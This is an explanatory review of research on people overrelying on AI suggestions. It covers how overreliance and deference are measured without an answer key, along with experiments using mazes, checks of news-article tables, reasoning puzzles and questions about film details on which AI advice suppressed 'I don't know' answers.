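# Overreliance on AI suggestions in interpretive decisions whose errors are hard to verify

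## What overreliance means, and how to measure it without an answer key

Overreliance on AI means accepting an AI system's suggestion when it is wrong. Researchers use the term in studies of decision support, where software proposes an answer and a person makes the decision, partly to catch the software's mistakes. For example, a radiologist might look at an X-ray on which a program has marked a shadow, or an analyst might ask a coding agent which statistical method to use.

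Most experiments on overreliance use tasks with an answer key, so researchers can count how many wrong suggestions people accepted. But people also ask AI systems interpretive questions, which have no answer key because competent people can defend different answers from the same evidence. For other decisions, the correct answer becomes known only years later. In both cases, bad suggestions are hard for users to recognise and for researchers to count. The counting problem comes first, because any claim that people rely too heavily on AI in interpretive work depends on a sound way to measure overreliance.

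### Reliance, trust and bias

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) defines overreliance as accepting a wrong suggestion, underreliance as rejecting a right one, and appropriate reliance as accepting right suggestions and rejecting wrong ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which more measured overreliance (13) than underreliance (8).

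All of these terms describe behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, a belief or feeling that the system will help. It often doesn't match what people do. A driver who has little trust in her satnav may still follow it because she is late. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists saving time and reducing workload among the reasons other than trust that people rely on a system. Users' ratings of their trust in an AI are therefore poor evidence of how many of its errors they accept.

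Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking for evidence oneself. It can cause overreliance, but a user may also overrely without it, by examining the evidence carefully, misreading it and accepting a wrong suggestion. Nor does automation bias always lead to overreliance, since someone who accepts every suggestion unread will rarely be wrong if the AI is good enough. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, a preference for human over algorithmic advice even when the algorithm does as well or better, and can lead to underreliance.

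In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object to defining overreliance as accepting wrong suggestions, which is still the common usage. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, the user alone is right 60% of the time, and the user can't tell the good suggestions from the bad. The user would do best on average by accepting everything, yet the common definition would count this as 100% overreliance because the user accepts every wrong suggestion. Guo and colleagues instead look only at cases where the person's own answer differs from the AI's, and define overreliance as following the AI more often in those cases than an ideally rational person with the same information would. This definition is better when there is an answer key, but it doesn't help without one, because nobody can work out what the ideal person would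 do without knowing how often the person and the AI are each right.

### Four situations

How far these definitions reach depends on what stands between the person and the right answer.

Sometimes a person can check whether a suggestion is right, and the time and effort this takes is called the verification cost. If a chatbot says a museum is open on Mondays, checking the museum's website takes a minute. But Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, cite an estimate that 88% of utterances in information-seeking tasks contain a claim worth checking, so nobody will check them all. Skipping the check can have serious consequences. Ibrahim and colleagues describe lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that a chatbot had made up, although anyone could have looked them up.

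Sometimes a correct answer exists, but the person can't check it when they have to decide. A walker photographs a mushroom and an app identifies it as an edible species. She has no phone signal, no field guide and nobody to ask. She can either judge whether the app's answer looks plausible or leave the mushroom where it is.

Sometimes the right answer becomes known late, or never. Suppose a homeowner asks an AI whether to repair or replace an old boiler, and repairs it. After three winters he knows how the repaired boiler did, but he will never know how a new one would have done. For cases like this, Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance by outcomes. If a person relied on the AI and did not get the result they wanted, that counts as overreliance, even if the result takes weeks to appear. This gives researchers something to record, but it makes the measure depend partly on luck,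 since following sound advice to repair a boiler would count as overreliance if the boiler happened to fail.

Finally, several answers may be defensible. If a restaurant review praises the food, complains of an hour's wait and gives three stars, people can reasonably disagree about whether it is positive. More time would not settle the question, because there is no hidden fact to find. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes professional decisions of this kind, where the choice depends on the decision-maker's experience and values.

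The walker's decision can still count as overreliance, because an experimenter who knows the species can score it. The boiler decision can't be scored until later, if ever. The term "overreliance" doesn't apply to the restaurant review, because neither accepting nor rejecting the label "positive" is an error. A researcher can still test whether the AI's suggestion changed the decision. Deference is a shift toward the suggestion, whether or not the suggestion is right.

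A case can move from one of these situations to another over time. The walker can check the mushroom at home with a field guide. An ambiguous medical trace may have several defensible readings tonight, but the outcome may be known by next week.

### What an acceptance rate hides

In a hypothetical case, an AI makes 100 suggestions, and 80 are right. The user accepts 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones.

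| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| AI wrong | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

With the answer key, overreliance is 12 of 20, or 60%, and underreliance is 8 of 80, or 10%. If the questions are yes-or-no, so that rejecting a wrong suggestion gives the right answer, the user gets 72 + 8 = 80 correct. Accepting every suggestion would have given the same score. Reviewing the suggestions didn't improve the score because the user rejected eight wrong ones but also eight correct ones.

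Without an answer key, only the bottom row is left: 84 suggestions accepted and 16 rejected. The 84 might be 80 right suggestions and 4 wrong ones, which would make overreliance 20%, or 64 right and all 20 wrong, which would make it 100%. The final score could be anywhere from 64 to 96. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) makes the general point that the same share of followed recommendations is compatible with a range of accuracies. That range closes only as the share nears 100%, where the person's accuracy matches the AI's. The uncertainty is even greater in practice, because this calculation assumes the AI is right 80 times in 100, which nobody knows without a key.

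The 84 is not a clean measure of deference either, because the user would have given many of those answers anyway. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two fractions that help separate deference from prior agreement. The agreement fraction is the share of all decisions that match the AI's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the AI's answer. Suppose the user had written down an answer before seeing each suggestion, and 70 of the 100 already matched. If the user then switched on 14 of the other 30, the agreement fraction is 84% and the switch fraction is 14 of 30, or 47%.

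*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) warns that we cannot infer reliance from the 70 cases where the person and the AI already agreed. The AI may still have influenced the person in some of them. When an AI confirms a mistake, it can lead the person to stop looking for evidence, and counting how often people switch answers does not capture this effect.

### Measuring deference instead

Three other methods do without the key by giving up the question of who was right. They ask how far the AI moved people.

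The oldest habit in advice research is to take an answer, show the advice, and take a second answer. For numerical answers the result is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Someone planning a new kitchen guesses that the work will take 10 weeks. An AI estimates 20, and she revises her guess to 14. The weight is (14 − 10)/(20 − 10) = 0.4: she moved 40% of the way. Zero means she ignored the advice, one that she adopted it outright. (Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down in their appendix, which would make her score 2.5.)

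The fraction can be extreme or undefined when the first guess is close to the advice. With a first guess of 19 weeks and advice of 20, a final answer of 22 gives a weight of 3. If the first guess equals the advice, the formula divides by zero. The weights on advice reported in two papers can also be rather different quantities, depending on how they were averaged. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports both an average of individual weights and a pooled estimate, which gives more influence to rounds with a wide gap between the first guess and the advice. If one person closes a 2-week gap completely and another moves 4 weeks across a 20-week gap, their weights are 1 and 0.2. The average is 0.6, but a pooled least-squares fit gives about 0.21.

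The weight also doesn't show whether moving was wise. The move from 10 to 14 weeks helped if the kitchen takes 13 weeks, but hurt if it takes 9. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review had people decide before seeing the AI's advice, but plenty of real software shows its suggestion at once. The order could matter because of anchoring, the tendency for people's answers to be pulled toward the first answer they see. Someone who has already committed to 10 weeks may end up further from the AI's 20 than someone who saw the 20 first.

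A second method compares the decisions of people who see the AI's suggestion with those of comparable people who judge the same items without it, so nobody has to give a first answer before seeing the suggestion. Suppose 40 of 100 unassisted readers call the restaurant review positive. Another 100 readers see the AI's label "positive", and 65 of them agree with it. The shift is 25 percentage points. Treating the full 65% agreement as the AI's influence would more than double the estimate. The method suits labelling work, where several readings of a text are reasonable and people normally see the suggestion and the text together.

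The two groups have to be alike, and random assignment is the surest way to make them so. Even then, the shift is a net figure for the group. It doesn't show which readers' answers the AI changed, and readers who moved away from the AI's suggestion cancel out some who moved toward it. The shift is also limited by how many readers would have agreed with the AI anyway. If 95 of 100 unassisted readers would call a review positive, an AI suggestion of "positive" can raise that share by at most 5 percentage points, however deferential the readers are. Ambiguous items leave more room for a shift than clear ones, so a larger shift on ambiguous items doesn't necessarily mean that people defer more readily.

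The third method is the randomised lean. The researcher picks a question with two defensible options and randomly assigns which one the AI favours for each participant. Suppose 100 readers work with an AI that leans toward "positive", and 70 of them choose "positive". Another 100 work with an AI that leans toward "negative", and 30 choose "positive". *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) calculates the effect of the lean as the gap between the groups in the share choosing the same option, which here is 40 points. The gap would be zero if the AI had no influence and 100 if everyone deferred. The same result can also be reported as "70% went with the AI". That sounds stronger, but people who ignored the AI would match its random lean half the time, so the 70% must be compared with 50%.

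Unlike the other two methods, the coin flip separates the AI's influence from the merits of its suggestion. With an ordinary AI, a person may move toward the suggestion because it is better. When a coin flip decides which option the AI recommends, the merits of the options are the same in both groups, and only the AI's recommendation differs. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin used this method with 50 professional analysts in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*

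This measure works only if both options are defensible, which somebody has to judge in advance. It also captures only the pull between those two options. If the AI's framing of the question steers both groups away from a third option, the gap between the groups won't reflect that. Nor does the measure separate being persuaded from going along with the AI, a question Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open. A reader convinced by a good argument has used the advice properly. But if the opposite argument would have convinced the same reader just as easily, the label was determined by the coin flip that chose the AI's suggestion.

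## Mazes and documents, where errors can be checked at a price

In a maze with four exits, only one of which connects to the start, anyone patient enough can find the right exit. Researchers can therefore score every decision, and they can make checking easier or harder by changing the maze. Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes in five studies with 731 participants in all. They wanted to explain why, in earlier research, people who saw an AI's reasons accepted its wrong answers about as often as people who saw the answer alone, and sometimes more often. Designers had hoped that showing the reasons would help people catch the AI's mistakes.

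### The cost-benefit account

Earlier researchers had mostly blamed overreliance on habits of mind. For example, people anchor on the AI's answer, or take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh effort against reward, not always consciously, when they choose whether to accept a suggestion, check it, or ignore it and do the task alone. Accepting takes no effort but gives a wrong answer whenever the AI is wrong, while the other two options take work. On this account, people overrely on the AI when they accept a wrong suggestion because accepting seemed the best trade-off between effort and reward.

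*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance* puts this in words, while *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) builds a mathematical model around the same three choices. A stripped-down version is enough to see how the pieces fit. Let B be the value of a right answer, s the effort of doing the task alone, c the effort of checking, and p the chance, as the person sees it, that the AI is right. Suppose that checks never fail and that people who do the task alone always get it right. Then:

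accepting is worth pB

doing the task alone is worth B − s

checking first is worth B − c − (1 − p)s

The last term is there because a person who finds a mistake still has to do the task. Checking is better than accepting when (1 − p)(B − s) is greater than c, and better than doing the task alone when c is less than ps.

So if an explanation takes as long to check as the task takes to do, checking it is never the best option, however good the AI is. Vasconcelos and colleagues think many earlier experiments had this problem. In one, people answered questions about a passage, and reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage. In another, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the AI's explanation was a list of ingredients whose calories they had to estimate and add up. The account predicts that explanations will help more when the task is hard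 and the explanation is easy to check, and that people will accept fewer of the AI's mistakes when a right answer is worth more to them.

### Harder mazes, clearer routes and a bigger bonus

Participants recruited online had to pick the true exit of each maze from four options. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right on 80% of the mazes, close to the 83.5% people scored alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, which passed through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. Nobody learned during the main task whether their answers were right.

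The first study had 340 participants and three sizes of maze: 10 by 10 squares, 25 by 25 and 50 by 50. Among people who saw only the suggested exit, overreliance was much higher on medium mazes than on easy ones, by 3.97 units on the statistical model's scale (95% credible interval 2.53 to 5.48). Highlighting the route made no detectable difference on easy mazes. On medium mazes the estimated reduction in overreliance was 0.92, but the interval included zero (−0.31 to 2.08). On hard mazes highlighting clearly reduced overreliance, by 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76). These units appear to be log-odds, so the equivalent change in percentage points depends on the starting rate. For example, a drop of 1.74 would take someone from accepting 60% of wrong suggestions to accepting about 21%.

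The second study tests the account best because it changed the effort of checking without changing the information. Another 170 people saw the AI's route as written directions, such as "left, up, right", which they had to trace through the maze themselves. On both medium and hard mazes, they accepted 1.63 more wrong suggestions than people in the first study who saw the route highlighted (intervals 0.56 to 2.78 and 0.69 to 2.57). They did no better than people who saw no route.

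Vasconcelos and colleagues then tried to make mistakes as obvious as possible. For 16 new participants, the highlighted route stopped where it hit a wall. For another 15, the part beyond the wall turned blue, and none of them accepted a wrong suggestion. That group was tiny, the study was exploratory, and a colour change at the mistake nearly identifies it for the participant. But these participants earned nothing extra for right answers, so money can't be the only reason people check.

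A larger bonus did reduce overreliance, though. In the fourth study, 114 people solved hard mazes for a bonus of one cent per right answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. Overreliance was 0.93 lower (0.41 to 1.46) at 50 cents, which in the earlier illustration would be a fall from 60% to about 37%. Both incentives were small. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, someone who caught and corrected every mistake would gain an average of 10 cents per maze at the high bonus and a fifth of a cent at the low one. At the studies' usual pay of $4 for 20 minutes, people would earn those amounts in about 30 seconds and half a second, respectively.

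The last study measured how much 76 people valued the explanations. They chose repeatedly between solving a maze for 100 credits with only the AI's suggestion and solving it for fewer credits with the route as well. They were willing to give up about 17 more credits for the route on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for a written one.

Harder mazes may also increase overreliance because more people try to solve them and fail. Someone who gets lost in a large maze and falls back on the AI's exit has overrelied without deciding that the effort wasn't worth it. The first study can't separate such failures from decisions to avoid the effort. The bonus study is stronger evidence that people decide whether the effort is worth it, since the mazes were equally hard at both levels of pay.

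### An explanation has to allow a check

The highlighted route worked because people could see the mistake in it. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes the general claim that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. The explanation need not describe how the AI reached its conclusion, so a route drawn afterwards by a different program would work just as well if a person could trace it.

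They compare such explanations to solutions to NP-complete problems, which may take impractically long to find but are quick to check. For example, it can be very hard to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match, but checking a finished colouring only requires looking at each link once.

Most explanations in research on AI advice instead show which features of a case influenced the AI most. Fok and Weld give the example of a film review that praises the special effects and the theme, complains about the characters and ends by calling the film terrible. An AI wrongly labels the review positive and highlights the praise. The highlighted words are positive, so the explanation looks convincing, and the reader can discover the mistake only by reading the whole review, which is the task itself. The same technique does let the reader confirm the answer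 when the question is where Albert Einstein was born and the AI highlights "born in Ulm" in a trusted encyclopedia.

Even a good check may leave users with a lot of work. If the AI's route through a maze crosses a wall, the user knows that its argument has failed, but not which exit is right. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that classifies images and is right only 10% of the time, with explanations so clear that users always know when it is right. A user who is 80% accurate alone would reach 82% with it, and one who is 50% accurate alone would reach 55%. The gains are small because users would still have to classify nine images in ten themselves.

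To support their claim, Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from published studies and checked whether people with AI explanations did better than both the AI alone and people alone. In 24 cases, they judged that the explanation didn't allow verification. People with explanations failed to beat both in 21 of these. They succeeded in the other three, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. In all five cases where the explanation did allow verification, people with explanations beat both. These results fit the claim well, but they aren't an independent test of it. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were public, so knowing the results could have influenced their judgments, and the five cases that allowed verification include the mazes.

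The claim is discouraging for interpretive tasks. Fok and Weld borrow a distinction from research on group decisions between intellective tasks, where one member can demonstrate the right answer to the others, and judgmental tasks, where no one can. In a judgmental task, an explanation can make an answer more or less persuasive but cannot verify it.

### Documents, passages and reasons

Most people who check an AI's work check text. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people a task that resembles routine research work. An AI had filled in a table with facts from three news articles about research on threatened animals, listing each study's location, technology, findings and recommendations, and the threat to the animal. Irons and colleagues replaced about 30% of the entries with plausible errors, and participants marked each entry as correct or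 incorrect.

The three groups had different material for checking the AI's answer. One group could open and search the full article. The other two groups, which could not open the article, saw either the three paragraphs that best matched the AI's answer in a keyword search or an explanation written by an AI.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
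| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| AI answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted (implied) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Right answers rejected (implied) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The last two rows are approximate because they are calculated from the two above them, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. They show why overall accuracy is a poor guide here. It differed little between the groups, and the differences could be due to chance, but the people who read AI explanations accepted roughly three in five of the wrong answers. Their score held up only because most answers were right and they rejected almost none of those. Irons and colleagues confirmed that this group was significantly worse at spotting wrong answers than either of the others. This group also reported more trust in the AI that had filled in the table, 5.4 on a seven-point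 scale against 4.1 with the full article.

The gap came mainly from answers that drew on several parts of an article. When the answer was a location or a technology, the kind of support made no significant difference to accuracy. When it was a list of threats or a summary of findings, people with the full article were more accurate than people with an AI explanation. Those with passages fell in between, though their shortfall could be due to chance. Compared with people who had the full article, readers of explanations accepted more of these answers and readers of passages accepted fewer. Three paragraphs may not contain everything a list of threats should include, and people who couldn't confirm an answer seem to have leaned towards rejecting it. Irons and colleagues ran this comparison as an exploratory analysis, so it needs repeating.

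What participants were told probably made the explanations more persuasive than they should have been. The researchers said that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not, so participants could reasonably have treated the explanation as an independent second opinion. But the prompt asked the AI to justify the answer it had been given, right or wrong, although it sometimes argued against wrong answers anyway.

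The experiment also changed two things at once, because the people who got an AI explanation got it instead of the article. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, all 208 participants could open two evidence documents with a click. Each participant judged an AI's verdicts on eight claims, such as one that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Some participants also saw an explanation of the verdict, others saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and the rest saw only the verdict and a percentage for the AI's certainty.

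This time the explanations did no detectable harm. People used the AI's wrong verdicts 39% of the time when they saw an explanation of the verdict, 32% when they saw an explanation of its certainty and 36% when they saw neither. Differences of that size could easily be chance, though the study was only large enough to detect a medium-sized effect and might have missed a smaller one. Among people who saw no explanation, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that saw one. People who saw explanations therefore read less, but apparently didn't miss more errors as a result.

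These percentages are not comparable with the 60% from the news articles, because Warren and colleagues asked people either to use the AI's verdict or to "do more research", which is an easier choice than declaring an answer wrong. In early trials, the researchers asked whether a claim was true, and people read the evidence and largely ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question and added a five-minute limit to draw attention back to the AI's output. Some people barely need the AI's suggestion when the evidence is easy to reach and they have time to read it.

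In the first experiment, passages and explanations had very different effects, though both were short and drew on the same article. The passages let readers compare the AI's answer with the article's text themselves. If the answer places a study in Alberta and the article's paragraphs describe the Scottish Highlands, a reader can see the mismatch. The explanation gave readers a conclusion instead of the text to compare, so to find the mistake they had to find a flaw in an argument that the AI had written to support its answer. The explanation took less time to read than the article, but it made a wrong answer no easier to recognise. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, draw a similar conclusion from a review of research on chatbots and other AI advisers. They write that sources make an answer easier to check, while an explanation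 may make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

That fits the cost-benefit account, though the effort that matters is that of finding an error rather than reaching a decision. People who check may still miss errors. Yazan and colleagues found that overreliance remained in their chatbot study even though 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, and some people checked the chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot.

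### Puzzles that take seconds to check

If people accepted wrong answers only because checking takes effort, they should rarely accept one they could check in a few seconds. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think that the ball costs 10 cents. A quick sum shows that this is wrong, because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Finding the right answer, 5 cents, takes more thought.

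Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles of this type, each with a tempting wrong answer, and an AI chatbot they could consult. The chatbot gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short rationale either way. In the first experiment, with 359 participants, those with access to the chatbot consulted it on about half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed it 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with little or no scrutiny, in place of their own reasoning.

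The 80% follow rate greatly overstates the harm. It covers only the puzzles on which people asked for help, which were presumably more often the ones they found hard. The wrong answer was also the one that comes to mind first, so many of those who followed it might have given it anyway. People without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71% when it would give the right answer and 32% when it would give the wrong one, including puzzles on which they never consulted it. Access to a chatbot that would mislead them therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points, which is still a serious loss.

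Shaw and Nave count anyone who consulted the chatbot and followed its wrong answer as having surrendered. This includes people who thought about the puzzle and got it wrong, as well as people who didn't think at all. Surrender is a state of mind, but they infer it mostly from the pattern of people's answers.

Two further experiments changed the time pressure and the rewards. In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle, which should make checking less attractive. They followed wrong answers about as often as people without a deadline (72% against 75%). Shaw and Nave then pooled all three experiments and looked at the puzzles on which people had consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. There, the deadline seemed to raise the odds that people followed the chatbot rather than correctly overriding it, but the estimate is very imprecise (odds ratio 3.19,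 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 9.88).

Rewards combined with feedback had a clearer effect. In the third experiment, with 450 people, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. This group rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. The result agrees with the maze study, but it can't show whether the money or the feedback caused the difference. Feedback also tells people how often the chatbot is wrong, which gives them a reason to check its answers regardless of pay. The group still followed most of the wrong answers, but they had few chances to learn, because each person could consult the chatbot on only six puzzles and it was wrong on about three of them on average.

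### Why people skip a cheap check

The cost-benefit account can accommodate these results, because the reward for checking depends on p, the person's estimate of how likely the AI is to be right. Someone who puts p at 99% expects to gain almost nothing from checking and may not think it is worth even a few seconds. Two findings from Shaw and Nave's first experiment suggest this explanation. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and people with access to the chatbot were more confident in their own answers (77 versus 65 on a 100-point scale), even though about half of what it told them was wrong.

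But this makes the account harder to test. If researchers infer how much a person doubted the AI from whether the person checked, the account will fit any result. They would need to measure doubt separately, which they seldom do. Blanchard and colleagues list 18 studies of how people deal with AI errors. All 18 cover reliance, but only six cover checking and two cover scepticism.

Ability matters as well, because checking an answer is easy only for people who can recognise a wrong one. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers, which is hard to explain by effort alone.

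Making a check easier can greatly reduce overreliance, as the highlighted routes show, but only if people have some reason to suspect a mistake and can recognise one when they see it. An interface can help with any of these, but not when no check is available, such as when someone has to answer a question about a film they can't watch.

The account also doesn't by itself imply that people will defer more wherever checking is harder. In the mazes without a highlighted route, checking a suggestion meant solving the maze, so a harder maze increased the effort of both checking and doing the task alone. In interpretive work, checking can be hard even when deciding alone is easy. Nobody can verify a label on an ambiguous restaurant review, but reading the review and choosing a label takes less than a minute. In such cases the formula favours deciding for oneself, provided that people see some value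 in an answer of their own. That value is unclear, because B stands for the reward for a right answer, and several labels may be defensible. Vasconcelos and colleagues say they don't know whether their results extend to tasks without a correct answer, such as judging whether a comment is toxic.

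## Film details, where a factual answer cannot be checked on the spot

The turtle in Enzo d'Alò's animated film *Momo* has a green body and a brown shell. Anyone watching the film can see that, but someone asked about it in a survey has to remember, guess or admit to not knowing. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people six questions of this kind in five experiments. Participants could always decline to answer, so the researchers could measure whether people still say "I don't know" when an AI gives them an answer, which the maze and puzzle studies did not measure.

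### Six questions and a misleading AI

Other questions were about how Agatha wears her hair in *The Grand Budapest Hotel* and what Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Marcoccia and colleagues picked small visual details that people seldom write about online, because a language model trained mainly on text is likely to invent them. They used Step 3.5 Flash, which was easy to build into the survey, and never told participants the model's name. The model's invented answers were fluent. For example, Monica drives a blue 2008 Toyota, but in one suggestion she drove a 2007 Fiat 500 that reflected her practical nature.

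The researchers randomly assigned participants to have access to the AI or not. In the first experiment, those with access could send each question to the live model, which failed to respond to about one request in ten. To rule out those failures as a cause, the researchers repeated the experiment, this time showing anyone who asked for advice one of three answers the model had given earlier.

The other three experiments kept the recordings and added payments for about half of the participants, again chosen at random. These people earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In one experiment, everyone also rated their confidence after each question. In the next, the researchers dropped the ratings, which might have encouraged guessing, and repeated the payment rule at every question. In the last, the AI's answer appeared beside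 the question without anyone asking for it.

| Experiment | Participants | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live AI | 314 | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Recorded advice | 310 | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Confidence ratings | 812 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Payment reminders | 843 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
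| | | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Advice shown unasked | 853 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

*AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) presents three results together: "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. These figures come from different groups of people. The fall in "I don't know" answers is the largest of the eight in the table. The accuracy figures pool the participants without money at stake in the last three experiments, and the confidence figures come from one experiment.

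People with no money at stake declined to answer 1% to 6% of the questions when they had the AI, and 17% to 44% when they didn't. The size of the drop therefore depends mostly on how readily people admitted they didn't know when they had no AI.

Declining also covers more than admitting ignorance. Two of the researchers sorted the answers by hand and counted blanks and random typing as declining, while a hedged guess such as "green?" counted as an answer. Without the AI, some people may have left the box empty because they couldn't be bothered to answer, while the AI gave them something to copy.

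### Where the wrong answers came from

When the AI gave advice unasked and no money was at stake, the share of wrong answers rose from 38% to 92%. The share of declined questions fell by 33 percentage points, and the share of right answers fell by 20. The AI therefore did more than fill gaps in people's knowledge, and Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that some people gave up answers they knew or could have reached.

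The researchers don't report how often people followed the advice, but the scores allow a rough check. One of the 18 recorded suggestions, that the turtle is green, is on the researchers' list of acceptable answers. Someone who copied every suggestion would score about 6% on average, or somewhat more if they shortened "white uniforms with dark blue trim" to "white", which also counts as correct for the football team in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The actual score was 7%, about what copying every suggestion would produce.

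The scoring probably makes the loss of knowledge look larger than it was. "A car" was an acceptable answer to the question about Monica, so a person who had never seen the film could get it right with a vague guess, but would get it wrong by copying "Fiat 500". In such cases the AI replaced a vague guess with a false detail, which is harmful but isn't the same as overriding a memory.

Without the AI or money, people rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 on average and got 28% of the questions right. With the AI, average confidence was 76 and accuracy was 10%. People who declined to answer also gave ratings, presumably low ones, but these explain little of the difference. Even if they had all chosen zero, the rest of the group without AI would have averaged only about 36. In the puzzle experiment where Shaw and Nave collected ratings after every answer, people were about equally confident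 whether the chatbot had been set to give the right answer or the wrong one. People's confidence after taking AI advice is therefore a poor guide to whether an answer needs checking.

### Advice people asked for and advice they didn't

The effect persisted when the AI's advice appeared automatically, as suggestions often do in search engines and writing assistants. This matters because people who choose to consult an AI might already have decided to rely on it, which could explain why they follow it. With no money at stake, people declined 2% of the questions when they had to request the advice and 1% when it appeared automatically. With money at stake, the figures were 8% and 7%.

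Accuracy was slightly lower with unrequested advice than with requested advice, at 7% versus 11% when no money was at stake and 14% versus 16% when it was. The researchers tested the two kinds of advice in separate experiments, so these small differences mean little. The two situations also differed less than they sound. When no money was at stake, people who had to ask for advice did so on an average of 5.3 of the six questions, so nearly all of them saw most of the AI's answers.

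An older experiment on internet access found the opposite effect. In the University of Waterloo's *Access to the Internet makes us less willing to say we know things*, Evan Risko describes asking about 100 people general-knowledge questions, such as the capital of France. They were about 5% more likely to say they didn't know when they had internet access. But saying "I don't know" meant they then had to look up the answer. In the film experiments it was a final response, and the AI's answer was already available when people decided whether to give it. Access to information doesn't in itself make people reluctant to admit ignorance. Whether the information comes before or after they respond probably matters a good deal.

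### What money changed

Marcoccia and colleagues expected money to make people decline more often and the AI to weaken that effect. The first prediction was partly right. Without the AI, the rate of declining rose by 4 to 9 percentage points, but the rise was statistically clear only in the experiment with payment reminders. With the AI, the rate rose by about 6 points in each of the last two experiments and hardly at all in the one with confidence ratings.

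The researchers found no sign in any of the three experiments that the AI weakened the effect of money, but that result depends on measuring the effect in percentage points. With payment reminders, money raised the rate of declining to answer from 32% to 41% without the AI, an increase of about a quarter. With the AI, it raised the rate from 2% to 8%, roughly quadrupling it. When one group starts so close to zero, equal changes in percentage points don't show that both groups responded equally.

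Money also made people ask for advice less, by half to three-quarters of a question out of six, and it raised accuracy among people with the AI by 5 to 7 points. They may have ignored the AI more often or looked for the answers elsewhere, but the researchers didn't record web searches. In the last two experiments, money had no effect on the accuracy of people without the AI, which is evidence against a general increase in searching. A strange suggestion from the AI could still have prompted some people to look it up.

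None of this made people with the AI do nearly as well as those without it. In the experiment with payment reminders, the payment rule implies an average loss over the six questions of about 36 cents with the AI and about 3 cents without it. Marcoccia and colleagues call their incentives modest and leave open whether larger sums or a threat to reputation would have a larger effect. But a possible gain or loss of 60 cents was not small relative to the basic fee of 30 pence.

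### Was it a mistake to believe the AI?

Following good advice is sensible, so a study with a reliable AI can't easily show whether people have lost judgement or are delegating efficiently. Marcoccia and colleagues got around this by using misleading questions, on which the AI's advice was nearly always wrong. They argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool therefore can't explain why "I don't know" answers disappeared.

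But the participants didn't know that the tool was unreliable. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can blame poor results on bias only if they gave participants the information a rational person would need to find the best decision. Someone who takes an umbrella because rain is forecast hasn't made a mistake if the day turns out dry. Hullman and colleagues examined 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that claimed to find flaws in people's judgement, and judged that only 10 met this standard.

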